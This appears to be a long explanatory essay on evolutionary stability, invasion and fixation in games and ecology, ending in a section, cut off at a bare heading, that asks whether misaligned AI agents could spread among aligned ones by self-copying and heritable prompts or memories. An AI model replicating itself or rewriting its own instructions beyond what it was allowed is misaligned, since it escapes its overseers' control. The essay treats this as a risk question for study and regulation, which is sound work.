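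But a mixed colony may be more fragile. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*, Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore found that colonies with many cheaters could survive but withstood a sudden shock less well than colonies of cooperators alone. The colonies also spiraled toward equilibrium as the proportion of cheaters changed. A replicator equation with two strategies can't produce a spiral, because it tracks a single share that can only rise or fall. The spiral arises because colony size and the proportion of cheaters affect each other.

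### Limits of the test

The two-part test assumes that individuals meet in pairs, at random, in an infinite population. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* describes this as a fresh random draw for every game. If individuals tend to meet others of their own type, a barrier can disappear. Hare hunters lose their 30 percent barrier if a rare deer hunter meets other deer hunters in more than three-sevenths of its hunts, because the deer hunter then earns more than 3. Partners who meet repeatedly can also respond to each other's earlier moves, which the payoffs of a single meeting don't account for.

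Payoffs may also depend on how crowded a population is. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes yeast cells that form clusters and sink together, and cheaters that attach to the clusters without the burden of forming them. The cheaters attached often and did well in dense cultures but struggled to persist in sparse ones, although they grow faster on their own. The share of cheaters alone was therefore not enough to predict their success.

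An ESS is stable only against the strategies included in the model. If Mouse and Hawk were the only strategies in the 1973 simulation, the stable mix would have 57 percent Hawks, and everyone would earn about 24 points. A Bully would earn 37 in that mix and so could invade. A mix of 58 percent Hawks and 42 percent Bullies resists all three remaining strategies. Its members earn 20.4 points, while the best alternative, Mouse, earns 19.5. The same payoffs that favoured Retaliator thus allow a second stable population with many dangerous fighters. Zeeman also found a stable mix of hawks and bullies in a four-strategy version of the game, which he had adjusted so that tiny changes in payoffs did not alter the result. This weakens Maynard Smith and Price's conclusion that individual selection favours limited fighting, because the outcome also depends on the population's starting mix.

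Huttegger and Zollman (2010) make a related criticism in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*. They liken the ESS to economists' refinements of Nash equilibrium, which judge an equilibrium by whether it persists under one particular kind of disturbance. For the ESS, that disturbance is a mutation. The test does not cover whether a population would ever reach the ESS. In the hunting game, hunting deer and hunting hare both pass the test, but if every starting share is equally likely, 70 percent of populations end up hunting deer and 30 percent hunting hare.

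The test also considers only one mutant at a time. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that a strategy that resists several mutants at once never mixes actions, so the hawk–dove mix fails this stricter test. Suppose 97 percent of animals fight as hawks 40 percent of the time, 1 percent are pure hawks, and 2 percent are pure doves. Hawks then make up slightly less than 40 percent of opponents, so the pure hawks earn more than the residents. The failure is mild. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem that the average behaviour returns to an ESS whatever mixture of types produces it, so the proportion of hawk-like behaviour returns to 40 percent, though the mutants may remain.

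## Cooperators and defectors in repeated games

The two-part test for an ESS compares what strategies earn in single meetings with random partners. Many animals meet the same partner again and can respond to what it did before. Game theorists usually study such partnerships with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A player earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does, so defection is the only ESS when players meet once, even though each would earn more if both cooperated.

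Suppose each round of the repeated game has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, so a partnership lasts ten rounds on average. The players must not know which round is the last. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that nobody can retaliate after a known last round, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last round, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first.

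*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous after winning a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs.

### Reciprocators against defectors

A reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, and a defector always defects. Two reciprocators cooperate throughout and earn 3 × 10 = 30 each. Two defectors earn 10 each. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the defector earns 5 in the first round and the reciprocator earns 0. Both then defect for nine more rounds on average, which adds 9 to each total.

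| Average total for | with a reciprocator | with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a reciprocator | 30 | 9 |
| a defector | 14 | 10 |

A reciprocator never earns more than its partner, whoever the partner is. It does well overall because pairs of reciprocators earn so much.

Neither strategy can invade when rare, because a lone reciprocator earns 9 among defectors earning 10, and a lone defector earns 14 among reciprocators earning 30. If a share p of the population are reciprocators and partners meet at random, reciprocators earn 9 + 21p and defectors earn 10 + 4p. These are equal when p is 1/17, or about 6 percent. Reciprocators decline below this share and take over above it, so at least 63 would have to arrive at once to take over a population of 1,000 defectors.

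If partnerships last n rounds on average, the tipping share of reciprocators is 1/(2n − 3). It is a third with three rounds and 1 in 197 with a hundred. With two rounds or fewer, reciprocators can't win at any share.

### Clusters of reciprocators

In 1981, Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton showed how reciprocators can invade without reaching the tipping share. Suppose a few reciprocators live near one another, so a fraction x of each one's meetings are with other reciprocators. The defectors are so numerous that they hardly ever meet a reciprocator, so they earn 10. The reciprocators earn 30x + 9 × (1 − x), which exceeds 10 if x is more than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

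Suppose reciprocators make up 0.1 percent of the population. If they met others at random, 0.1 percent of their meetings would be with each other. They need this fraction to be 1/21, which is about 48 times as high. The required fraction stays the same however rare they are in the population.

Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. Among reciprocators, a defector earns 14 from a resident and 10 from another defector, both far below the 30 that residents earn from each other. Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, describe this as a general pattern for cooperation in pairs, and say that a slight tendency to meet one's own type destabilizes populations of defectors but not populations of cooperators.

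For any two strategies, preferential meeting changes the invasion test to

x × E(M, M) + (1 − x) × E(M, R) > E(R, R)

The ordinary test is the case x = 0. When x is positive, a type can grow from rarity because its members treat one another well, even if each does badly against residents. Clustering would also benefit a mutant that helped its own kind and exploited everyone else.

Hamilton had reached a similar condition for altruism between relatives. Suppose an individual gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. A rare type that always helps receives the benefit only when it meets its own kind, so it grows if x × b > c, where x is the chance of such a meeting. Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, has the relatedness r between the two individuals in place of x. For a rare inherited trait, r is the chance that a relative carries the trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor.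 It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1/32 for second cousins.

Repetition greatly reduces the relatedness that cooperation needs. If partners meet only once, cooperators invade defectors when their relatedness x satisfies 3x > 1, so cooperation could start among siblings but not among cousins. Over ten rounds, a reciprocator earns 9 points against a defector, 1 fewer than another defector would, and 30 points against another reciprocator. Meeting its own type therefore gains it 21 points, and the condition becomes 21x > 1, which first cousins easily meet.

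Clusters can form without the ability to recognize relatives if the young settle near their parents. But the calculation assumes that a cluster's offspring compete with the whole population for places to live. If they compete mostly with their own neighbours, part of the cluster's gain is offset by its own members' losses, and x must be higher.

Strategies can also recognize their own kind by behaviour. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, calculated the chance that each of 164 strategies would replace each of the others in a small population. The strategies best at resisting invasion used "handshakes", opening moves that let a player recognize a copy of itself. The best invaders were strategies the researchers had trained to maximize their total payoff. A handshake stops protecting a strategy once a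 mutant gives the same signal and then defects.

### Cooperators who never retaliate

Reciprocators that meet only each other never retaliate. If a mutant appears that always cooperates, both types earn 30 with every partner, so the mutants' share of the population can drift, as the share of Mice could among Retaliators.

A defector earns 50 from each of these unconditional cooperators and 14 from each reciprocator. If q is the share of unconditional cooperators, a rare defector earns 14 + 36q, which exceeds 30 when q is above 4/9, or about 44 percent.

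Defectors don't always take over after they invade. In a very large population in which 60 percent are unconditional cooperators, the replicator equation predicts that defectors rise to about a fifth of the population. By then the unconditional cooperators they exploit have become much less common, and the reciprocators drive the defectors out, leaving about 26 percent unconditional cooperators. There are too few reciprocators to stop the defectors only if unconditional cooperators start above 8/9, or 89 percent.

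García and van Veelen call such an event an *indirect invasion*, in which a neutral type drifts in and lets another type enter that could not have invaded on its own. Populations can leave defection in the same way. A suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, earns 10 among defectors, the same as a defector does, so it can drift in. A third type that cooperates twice before it starts copying earns about 8 from a defector but 27 from a suspicious player, because the suspicious player cooperates from the second round on. This third type invades once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population.

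Axelrod and Hamilton called tit-for-tat evolutionarily stable, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy, meaning a rule that never chooses at random, can be an ESS in this game. The two claims use different standards. No rare mutant earns more than tit-for-tat among reciprocators, but some earn the same. The second part of the ESS test requires the resident to earn more against such a mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

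A rare mutant that would only break even on its own can gain an advantage when a second rare mutant is present. Suppose a population of reciprocators includes some players who defect only after two defections in a row, and a few who play suspicious tit-for-tat, defecting first and then copying their opponent's last move. Against a suspicious player, a reciprocator earns about 24 because the two take turns exploiting each other. The more forgiving player earns 27 because it ignores the first defection and the two cooperate from then on. Forgiving players therefore gain on reciprocators as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious ones.

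According to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a series of papers over 15 years proved that no ESS exists when players have long-term relationships. García and van Veelen (2016) went further in *In and out of equilibrium I*, showing that if another round is likely enough, a population can leave any equilibrium, because some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

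García and van Veelen (2018) checked this with simulations. Each player was a machine with a list of states. Each state set the player's move and which state came next after each possible reply. Mutations could add, delete or alter states, with no limit on the number of states, and the population began as all defectors. In a typical run with 512 players, average payoffs rose to the level of cooperation, collapsed and rose again. They conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, and that how mutation explores the possible strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

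Despite this instability, van Veelen and Garcia (2010) expect populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, because of the kinds of indirect invasion that are possible. But how much cooperation a model predicts depends on which strategies it includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that a model with only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection contains two cooperative strategies and one uncooperative one. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation was moderately less common. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which modellers would normally leave out, could be about as common as unconditional defection.

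### Mistakes and mistaken identity

Neutral drift between types that differ only in how they retaliate requires that no one defects. If players sometimes defect by accident, retaliation occurs and these types no longer earn the same payoff.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a reply to Boyd and Lorberbaum, shows that a pure strategy can be an ESS if mistakes are always possible. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only mistakes could produce. Unconditional defection qualifies, because cooperating with a player who will always defect only lowers one's own payoff.

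Tit-for-tat fails this requirement. If one of two reciprocators defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two take turns defecting until the partnership ends or one of them makes another mistake. Counting from the round after the accident, the injured player can expect about 26 points by retaliating and 30 by cooperating.

A small change repairs the rule. The player who defected by accident accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn, and then both cooperate again. The injured player can now expect a payoff of 32 by retaliating, and the offender can expect 27 by accepting the retaliation, compared with 25 by defecting again. This works only if both players agree on who made the mistake. If one wrongly believes that the other defected, the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates too.

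Even where this rule is an ESS, selection protects it only weakly. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, an unconditional cooperator among players of the repaired rule loses 2 points whenever it fails to retaliate, or about 0.2 points in an average partnership worth 30 points.

Another strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But a defector playing against this strategy earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, about 31 in total, so it can invade directly. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the defector would earn only about 26 and could not invade.

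Remembering a partner's moves may reduce a player's payoff. Even a tiny reduction means that unconditional cooperators earn slightly more than reciprocators among reciprocators, so they spread by selection instead of by chance. Suspicious players earn slightly less than defectors among defectors. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) reports that unconditional defection then has a uniform invasion barrier, while every more cooperative equilibrium is open to indirect invasion. The working-paper version adds that if the reduction is small enough, "almost neutral" types still produce indirect invasions.

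All these calculations assume that a defector can't avoid partners who remember its defection. If it could leave after each round and always find a reciprocator who had never met it, it would earn 5 in every round, or 50 in ten rounds, and easily invade a population of reciprocators. Tit-for-tat therefore needs partners who stay together or who recognize each other when they meet again.

### Punishing defectors in groups

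In a large group, a cooperator who retaliates by defecting also hurts the other cooperators. It can instead punish a defector directly, giving up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. Punishers lose little when they are common, because few individuals then risk defecting. A rare punisher loses more, because it faces many defectors and usually has to punish them without help.

In Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles's 2010 model, individuals live in groups of 18 that last 25 periods on average. In each period, a member can give up a payoff of c to produce a benefit b, which the group shares equally. If b is 4c, a cooperator gets back only 0.22c from its own contribution. Punishment takes 1.5c from a defector, so a member does better by cooperating if defectors are certain to be punished.

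The punishers' cost falls steeply as their number grows. If n punishers act together against one defector, each pays 1.5c/n², as when many people confront one offender who can't fight back. In the first period, when everyone except the punishers defects, the costs are:

| Punishers in a group of 18 | Cost to each per defector | Cost to each of punishing all defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5c | 25.5c |
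| 2 | 0.38c | 6c |
| 4 | 0.09c | 1.3c |
| 8 | 0.02c | 0.2c |

Defectors start to cooperate once punished, but every member still defects one time in ten, by mistake or because cooperation costs it more than usual. If b = 4c, each member then gains 2.7c per period. A lone punisher spends 2.55c of this on punishing the remaining defections, which leaves too little to recover what it spent in the first period.

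The punishers in the model avoid this loss by coordinating. Before the first period, each punisher gives up 1.5c to signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal, it cooperates and punishes defectors. Otherwise, it defects and punishes nobody. A lone punisher therefore loses only the 1.5c.

This loss still keeps punishers out if groups form at random, because rare punishers almost never meet the others they need. Like reciprocators, they spread only above a minimum share. Boyd et al. then set the relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. With b at 4c, punishers who required one, two or three others to join them could invade from any starting share. They reached a stable mix with nonpunishers in which most groups cooperated. With b at 2c, they still couldn't invade.

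A lower cost of punishment therefore reduces how much punishers need to meet one another preferentially, but does not remove that need. The total cost of punishing a defector also falls as more punishers join in. If it stayed constant, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

Boyd et al. tested two ways of exploiting the punishers. A liar gives the signal, cooperates in the first period and then never punishes. The signal in the model costs enough to keep liars from invading. Another type cooperates when it sees enough signals but never signals or punishes. This type does invade, but it replaces the nonpunishers, and the punishers' share stays about the same. In groups with exactly the required number of punishers, any punisher who quit would lose the benefits of cooperation.

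The 2010 model doesn't allow defectors to punish cooperators, although people in some experiments punish cooperative group members. Under the same cost formula, 14 defectors acting together against one of four cooperators would each bear a cost of less than 0.01c. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, a 2014 book chapter, models this case. The success of rare punishers in the 2010 model therefore depends on defectors being unable to punish cooperators, as well as on honest signals and some relatedness.

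In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues found another route to cooperation, in which individuals can stay out of the group project and live on a modest fixed income. Boyd and Mathew (2007) explain in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* that without this option, punishers might displace defectors only after a very long time. Suppose each contribution of 1 triples and the participants share the result, while anyone who stays out earns 1. Where everyone defects, participants earn nothing, so those who stay out spread. Among them, a lone cooperator has no one to join and also earns 1, so it is at no disadvantage when rare. Two cooperators who meet earn 2 each, so cooperators increase.

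Punishers do as well as other cooperators while there are no defectors to punish, so they can become common by chance. They are the most abundant type in the long run, though defectors return from time to time and the cycle starts again. García and Traulsen use this model to argue that studies of punishment should include the punishment of cooperators from the start and let selection determine whether it matters.

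## The part played by chance

In the indirect invasions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, neutral types become common by chance. Positive invasion fitness means only that a type grows on average. Chance still eliminates most new types that have an advantage, because a new type usually starts as a single individual, which may die before it breeds.

### Why a lone newcomer often fails

Suppose a single snail arrives in the pond, with 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths a month. The next event in its life is a birth with probability 2/3 and its death with probability 1/3. Let x be the probability that its line eventually dies out. If the snail dies first, the line ends at once. If it breeds first, there are two snails, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability x × x. Therefore

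x = 1/3 + (2/3) × x²

The equation for the probability that a line dies out has two solutions, 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one is correct whenever births exceed deaths. Half of these lines therefore die out, even though the type's average numbers double every seven months.

With any birth rate b and death rate d, the same steps give x = d/b, which is 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of offspring in a lifetime. A snail with a monthly birth rate of 0.105 and a monthly death rate of 0.1 has an R0 of 1.05, so its line dies out with probability 1/1.05, or about 95 percent. If ten such snails arrive together and their lines grow or die out independently, all ten lines die out 61 percent of the time.

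This calculation treats each line as independent of the others, a simplification that Fisher made in 1922, according to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*.

J. B. S. Haldane worked out the best-known approximation in 1927. He considered a mutant that leaves 1 + s offspring on average, in a resident population whose members leave one each. He assumed that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which is what we would expect if each parent makes a great many seeds and each seed has the same tiny chance of growing up. The line dies out if the lines of all the offspring do, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

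x = e^(−(1 + s) × (1 − x))

If p = 1 − x is the chance of success, then ln(1 − p) = −(1 + s) × p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p − p²/2, so p is roughly 2s. This gives a mutant with a 5 percent advantage about a 10 percent chance of success, and the exact solution is 9.4 percent. Thirty-five percent of such mutants leave no offspring, and 80 percent of their lines have died out after ten generations.

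### Why the two answers differ by a factor of two

Haldane's mutant succeeds about twice as often as the snail with the same average number of offspring. The difference comes from how much that number varies. Smith and colleagues give the general approximation as

chance of establishment ≈ 2s / (variance in offspring number)

Establishment here means escaping early loss by chance. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives the exact equation for any offspring distribution. The table applies it to three ways of leaving 1.05 offspring on average:

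| Pattern of reproduction | Variance | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| Breeds once, with a Poisson number of offspring | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| Breeds at random times until it dies at a random time | 2.15 | 4.8% |
| Leaves ten offspring with probability 10.5%, otherwise none | 9.40 | 1.1% |

The snail's number of offspring varies twice as much because its lifespan varies too. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) proved the general formula for a broad class of models with constant population size in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*. Their proof requires the advantage to be small, but not so small that chance overwhelms it throughout the population.

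### Taking over a finite population

An established type may still be far from *fixation*, when its descendants have replaced the whole population. Patrick Moran's 1958 model gives the chance of fixation exactly. The population always has N members. At each step, one individual breeds and its offspring replaces a member picked at random. Each mutant is r times as likely to breed as each resident.

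However many mutants there are, their number is 1/r times as likely to fall by one at the next step as to rise by one. It follows that each additional mutant adds only 1/r times as much to the chance of fixation as the mutant before it. If the first adds p, the second adds p/r, the third p/r², and so on, and together all N must add up to 1. Therefore

p = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For a neutral mutant, r is 1, so all the increments are equal and p is 1/N. In a population of 1,000, a mutant with a 5 percent advantage has a 4.8 percent chance of taking over, compared with 0.1 percent for a neutral one. The advantage makes takeover about 48 times as likely, but about 95 in 100 such mutants still disappear.

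A harmful mutant can also take over by chance. With relative fitness r = 0.95 in a population of 20, it does so with probability 2.9 percent, compared with 5 percent for a neutral mutant. In a population of 1,000, the probability is about 3 in 10²⁴. The branching calculation leaves out this possibility because it treats the resident population as infinite.

Repeated arrivals can make success likely. If the mutant with a 5 percent advantage arrives fifty times, whether separately or together, at least one line succeeds with probability 1 − 0.952^50, or about 91 percent. Fifteen arrivals give better than even odds. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* therefore separates whether a particular group will invade, which depends on the size of the growth rate, from whether the type will eventually invade, which depends only on its sign. How long this takes depends on how often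 newcomers arrive, and ecologists seldom have good data on arrival rates.

### When conditions change

In changing conditions, a bad year can hit all the newcomers together, so their lineages no longer die out independently. Ripa and Dieckmann (2013) note that a mutant is still certain to die out if its long-run growth rate is negative, but a higher growth rate doesn't always mean a better chance of becoming established.

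Peter Chesson and Robert Warner's lottery model shows how a rare species can increase when conditions vary from year to year. Each year, a fraction of the adult trees in a forest die, and seedlings take over the empty sites in proportion to the seeds each species produces. Suppose a rare species makes twice as many seeds per tree as the resident in half the years and half as many in the others. If 20 percent of adults die each year, the rare species multiplies by 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 in a good year and by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in a bad one. If 60 percent die, the factors are 1.6 and 0.7. In both forests, the rare species gains more in good years than it loses in bad ones, because some adults from the good years survive the bad ones. Ecologists call this the *storage effect*.

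Invasion fitness, which ecologists often call the mean growth rate when rare, is 0.038 in the first forest and 0.057 in the second. From these values, an ecologist would expect newcomers to succeed more often in the second.

Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) challenged this use of the mean growth rate in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence*. In simulations of the lottery model, they varied the strength of the fluctuations and how long conditions lasted relative to a generation. Species with the same mean growth rate could have different chances of invasion and different times to extinction. In some cases, a species became more likely to go extinct as its mean growth rate rose.

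Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, then proposed two formulas to replace the mean growth rate. Both give the chance that n newcomers reach a target number, F, before they die out:

chance = [1 − (1 + R × n)^q] / [1 − (1 + R × F)^q]

The formulas differ in how they calculate R and q from the same kind of records. The simpler one uses three quantities. The first is a, the average yearly gain per newcomer. V_e is the variance in growth that all newcomers share because they face the same conditions, and V_d is the variance due to each individual's own luck. Then

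R = V_e/V_d and q = 1 − 2a/V_e

This version works only if fluctuations and gains are small. The other starts from the mean growth rate when rare, m, and the variance V of the yearly change in the logarithm of numbers:

h = √(m² + V), k = 1/2 + m/(2h)

q = ln((1 − k)/k)/h and R = −2m/(q × V_d)

For the two forests, with 200 trees as the target and seedling numbers that vary as in Haldane's model, the second formula gives:

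| | 20% of adults die each year | 60% of adults die each year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth rate when rare | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Chance for 1 newcomer | 17% | 11% |
| Chance for 10 newcomers | 78% | 54% |
| Chance for 50 newcomers | 99% | 86% |

Newcomers succeed less often in the second forest, although their mean growth rate is one and a half times as high as in the first. The simpler formula agrees closely for the first forest, but for the second it gives 10, 50 and 82 percent, because the fluctuations there are too strong for the formula to be accurate.

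In *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution*, Dean and Shnerb (2020) attribute the problem to what they call diffusive trapping. Good and bad years change a small population by only a few individuals, so it tends to stay near zero, where a few unlucky deaths can wipe it out. They propose dividing the average yearly gain by half the variance of the yearly factor. A ratio above 1 means the type can invade, as a positive mean growth rate does, and a higher ratio also means a better chance. The ratio is 4.4 in the first forest and 1.5 in the second. Their approach ignores differences in individual luck, which is why Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb added V_d.

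The 2022 formulas predicted the results of computer simulations well, including those of a forest model that used measured seedling rates for two tropical tree species. But that work did not compare the formulas with records of real invasions. The formulas also need a long series of accurate counts, and counting errors can make the environment look more variable than it is.

Coexistence theorists accepted the calculations but not the conclusion that their method was unsound. In *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020) considered how long two species persist together as the habitat gets larger. This time increases only in proportion to the logarithm of the habitat's size if the weaker competitor's growth rate when rare is negative, but much faster if the rate is positive. They therefore recommend first finding out what makes the rate positive. They also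 note that estimating the mean growth rate takes less information than estimating the risk of extinction, which depends on the whole distribution of offspring numbers.

In their reply, *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence*, Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate was important but questioned whether its magnitude added much. The two forests suggest that they were right about magnitude. By Dean and Shnerb's formula, a forest ten times as large keeps both species about 2,800 times as long if 20 percent of adults die each year, but only about three times as long if 60 percent do. Both growth rates are positive, and persistence is far longer in the forest with the lower one.

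### The one-third rule

In an evolutionary game, a mutant's advantage changes as it spreads, so the ratio r in Moran's model is different at each step. In 2004, Martin Nowak and colleagues showed that in such games a mutant can be more likely than a neutral type to take over, even if the mutant does worse than the residents when rare.

If two strategies each do best when common, as with hunting deer and hunting hare, a mutant strategy earns more than the resident one only above a certain share of the population, its tipping share. In a large population of size N where payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, a single mutant's chance of fixation is above 1/N if the strategy's tipping share is less than one-third.

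The one-third comes from adding up the mutant's advantage at every number of mutants on the way to fixation. An advantage when there are few mutants improves the chances of reaching every later number, so the advantage when there are i mutants counts N − i times. These weights fall linearly as the mutant's share rises, so the average share, weighted this way, is one-third. Since the advantage also changes linearly with the share, its weighted average equals its value at one-third.

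Selection slightly favours a lone deer hunter because the tipping share for deer hunters is 30 percent, below one-third. A lone hare hunter among deer hunters does worse than a neutral type. Selection also favours a lone reciprocator among defectors if partnerships last more than three rounds on average, because the tipping share is then below one-third.

Suppose partnerships last ten rounds, and each point of total payoff raises an individual's rate of breeding by 0.1 percent. In a population of 1,000, a lone reciprocator replaces the defectors with probability 0.27 percent, nearly three times the chance for a neutral mutant. A lone defector replaces a population of reciprocators with probability of about 1 in 700,000. The invasion test for an infinite population would miss this difference, because neither strategy can invade the other there.

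The rule fails when selection is stronger or the population much larger. If each point of payoff raises breeding by 1 percent, a lone deer hunter among 999 hare hunters has less than a twentieth of the neutral chance of taking over. The reciprocators must reach one-seventeenth of the population by luck before selection helps them, which is about 59,000 individuals in a population of a million. If each point raises breeding by 0.1 percent, a lone reciprocator's chance of taking over a population of that size is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

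### Endless rare mutation

If new mutants keep arising, a population will eventually leave any state. Suppose that in the population of 1,000, reciprocators and defectors occasionally produce each other at equal rates, and that each mutant line takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population would spend about 1,800 times as long with reciprocators as with defectors, because a lone reciprocator is that much more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of reciprocators. Even so, a lone reciprocator among defectors almost always dies out.

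In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, studied how such a process behaves in the long run when mutations are very rare. A state is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there as the mutation rate shrinks towards zero.

Suppose each of ten hunters chooses the prey that would have been best given what the whole group hunted in the last round, but makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If all hunt hare, more than 30 percent must hunt deer by mistake before the others follow, so at least four must make the mistake in the same round. This happens about twice in a million rounds. If all hunt deer, at least eight must hunt hare by mistake, which happens about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds. The group therefore hunts deer all but about two-billionths of the time. Both states are evolutionarily stable, but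 only hunting deer is stochastically stable.

The stochastically stable state isn't always the one with the highest payoff. If a hare hunter earned 5 points whatever its partner did, the tipping share of deer hunters would be 71 percent. The group would need eight mistakes to leave hare hunting but only three to leave deer hunting, so it would spend nearly all its time hunting hare. Each member would then earn 5 points, although everyone would earn 7 by hunting deer.

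Young's method also covers games with more than two stable states. For every move from one state to another, we find the fewest simultaneous mistakes that would cause it. For each state, we then find the set of moves that leads there from all the other states and needs the fewest mistakes in total. The state with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

The predicted outcomes may take too long to arrive to matter. With ten hare hunters, it takes about half a million rounds on average for four to make a mistake in the same round. With a hundred, 31 must do so, which takes about 3 × 10³⁶ rounds. In a large population where everyone responds to everyone else, the starting point therefore matters far more than stochastic stability.

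Glenn Ellison showed in the same year that the wait can be short if individuals respond only to their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 hare hunters stand in a ring, and each hunts only with the two beside it. A hunter with one deer-hunting neighbour meets deer hunters half the time, which is above the tipping share, so it switches to deer. The change can start when two adjacent hunters hunt deer by mistake in the same round, which happens about once every ten rounds. Deer hunting then spreads by one hunter on each side per round, so it covers the ring within about 500 rounds. The first pair of mistakes comes sooner in a larger ring, because there are more places where it can occur.

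### Networks that help or hinder a rare type

In 2005, Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Nowak studied how a network changes the chance of fixation for a mutant with a constant advantage. They placed Moran's model on a network in which each offspring replaces one of its parent's neighbours. If every position is replaced equally often, as on a ring or a regular grid, the chance of fixation is the same as in a well-mixed population, however slowly the mutants spread.

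A star has one central position linked to many outer ones, which have no links to each other. On a large star, a mutant that starts at a random position takes over with probability 1 − 1/r², where r is its fitness relative to the residents. For a 5 percent advantage, this is 9.3 percent, almost double the 4.8 percent in a mixed population. The advantage counts twice because the mutant's descendants have to take the centre and then spread from there to other outer positions. For the same reason, a harmful mutant is less likely to take over on a star than in a mixed population.

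Other networks cancel the advantage. In a chain where offspring move only downwards, the individual at the top is never replaced, and its descendants eventually fill the chain. A mutant can take over only if it arises at the top, so a mutant that arises at a random position in a chain of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of taking over, whatever its advantage.

The benefit of a star depends on where mutants arise. If mutations occur when an individual breeds, most new mutants on a star appear at the centre, because the outer individuals all send their offspring there. Offspring from the outer individuals soon replace these mutants, so the star no longer improves their odds.

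The order of births and deaths also matters. If an individual dies first and its neighbours then compete to fill the gap, a star-shaped network suppresses a mutant's advantage instead of amplifying it. In 2015, Laura Hindersin and Arne Traulsen compared the two orders on many small random networks. Most of the networks raised an advantageous mutant's chance of taking over when births came first and lowered it when deaths came first.

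## Whether AI systems form a population that can be invaded

A company gets more AI agents by starting more copies of a program, and better ones by training a new model or rewriting the agents' instructions. Animals, by contrast, reproduce and pass on traits to their young. To ask whether a few misaligned agents would multiply among many aligned ones, we first have to decide what counts as a birth, a death and an inherited trait for AI agents.

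### What selection requires

Selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass their differences on to their copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* argues that AI models already meet these conditions. People can copy them, their parameters and training data vary, and people are more likely to reuse or deploy some of them because of how they perform.

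An agent can inherit more than its model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also count prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that customize a model) as heritable. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore be different types if they follow different standing instructions.

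Rana and Singh suggest that regulators look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model, asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, what produces the changes, what makes some variants more common than others, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers or cloud servers. A chatbot that forgets its conversations passes on nothing it learned from them. By contrast, in a recent system called Continual Harness, an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

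The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that whole AI systems are the right unit of selection. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes his argument that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that a single "system" may be dozens of models that start up for one task and then shut down. This is a good reason not to treat each running agent as an individual animal. But animals' bodies are short-lived too, and selection among them still changes which genes are common. An ecologist could likewise count how many agents are running on a given set of weights and instructions, however briefly each one runs.

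### Breeders and ecosystems

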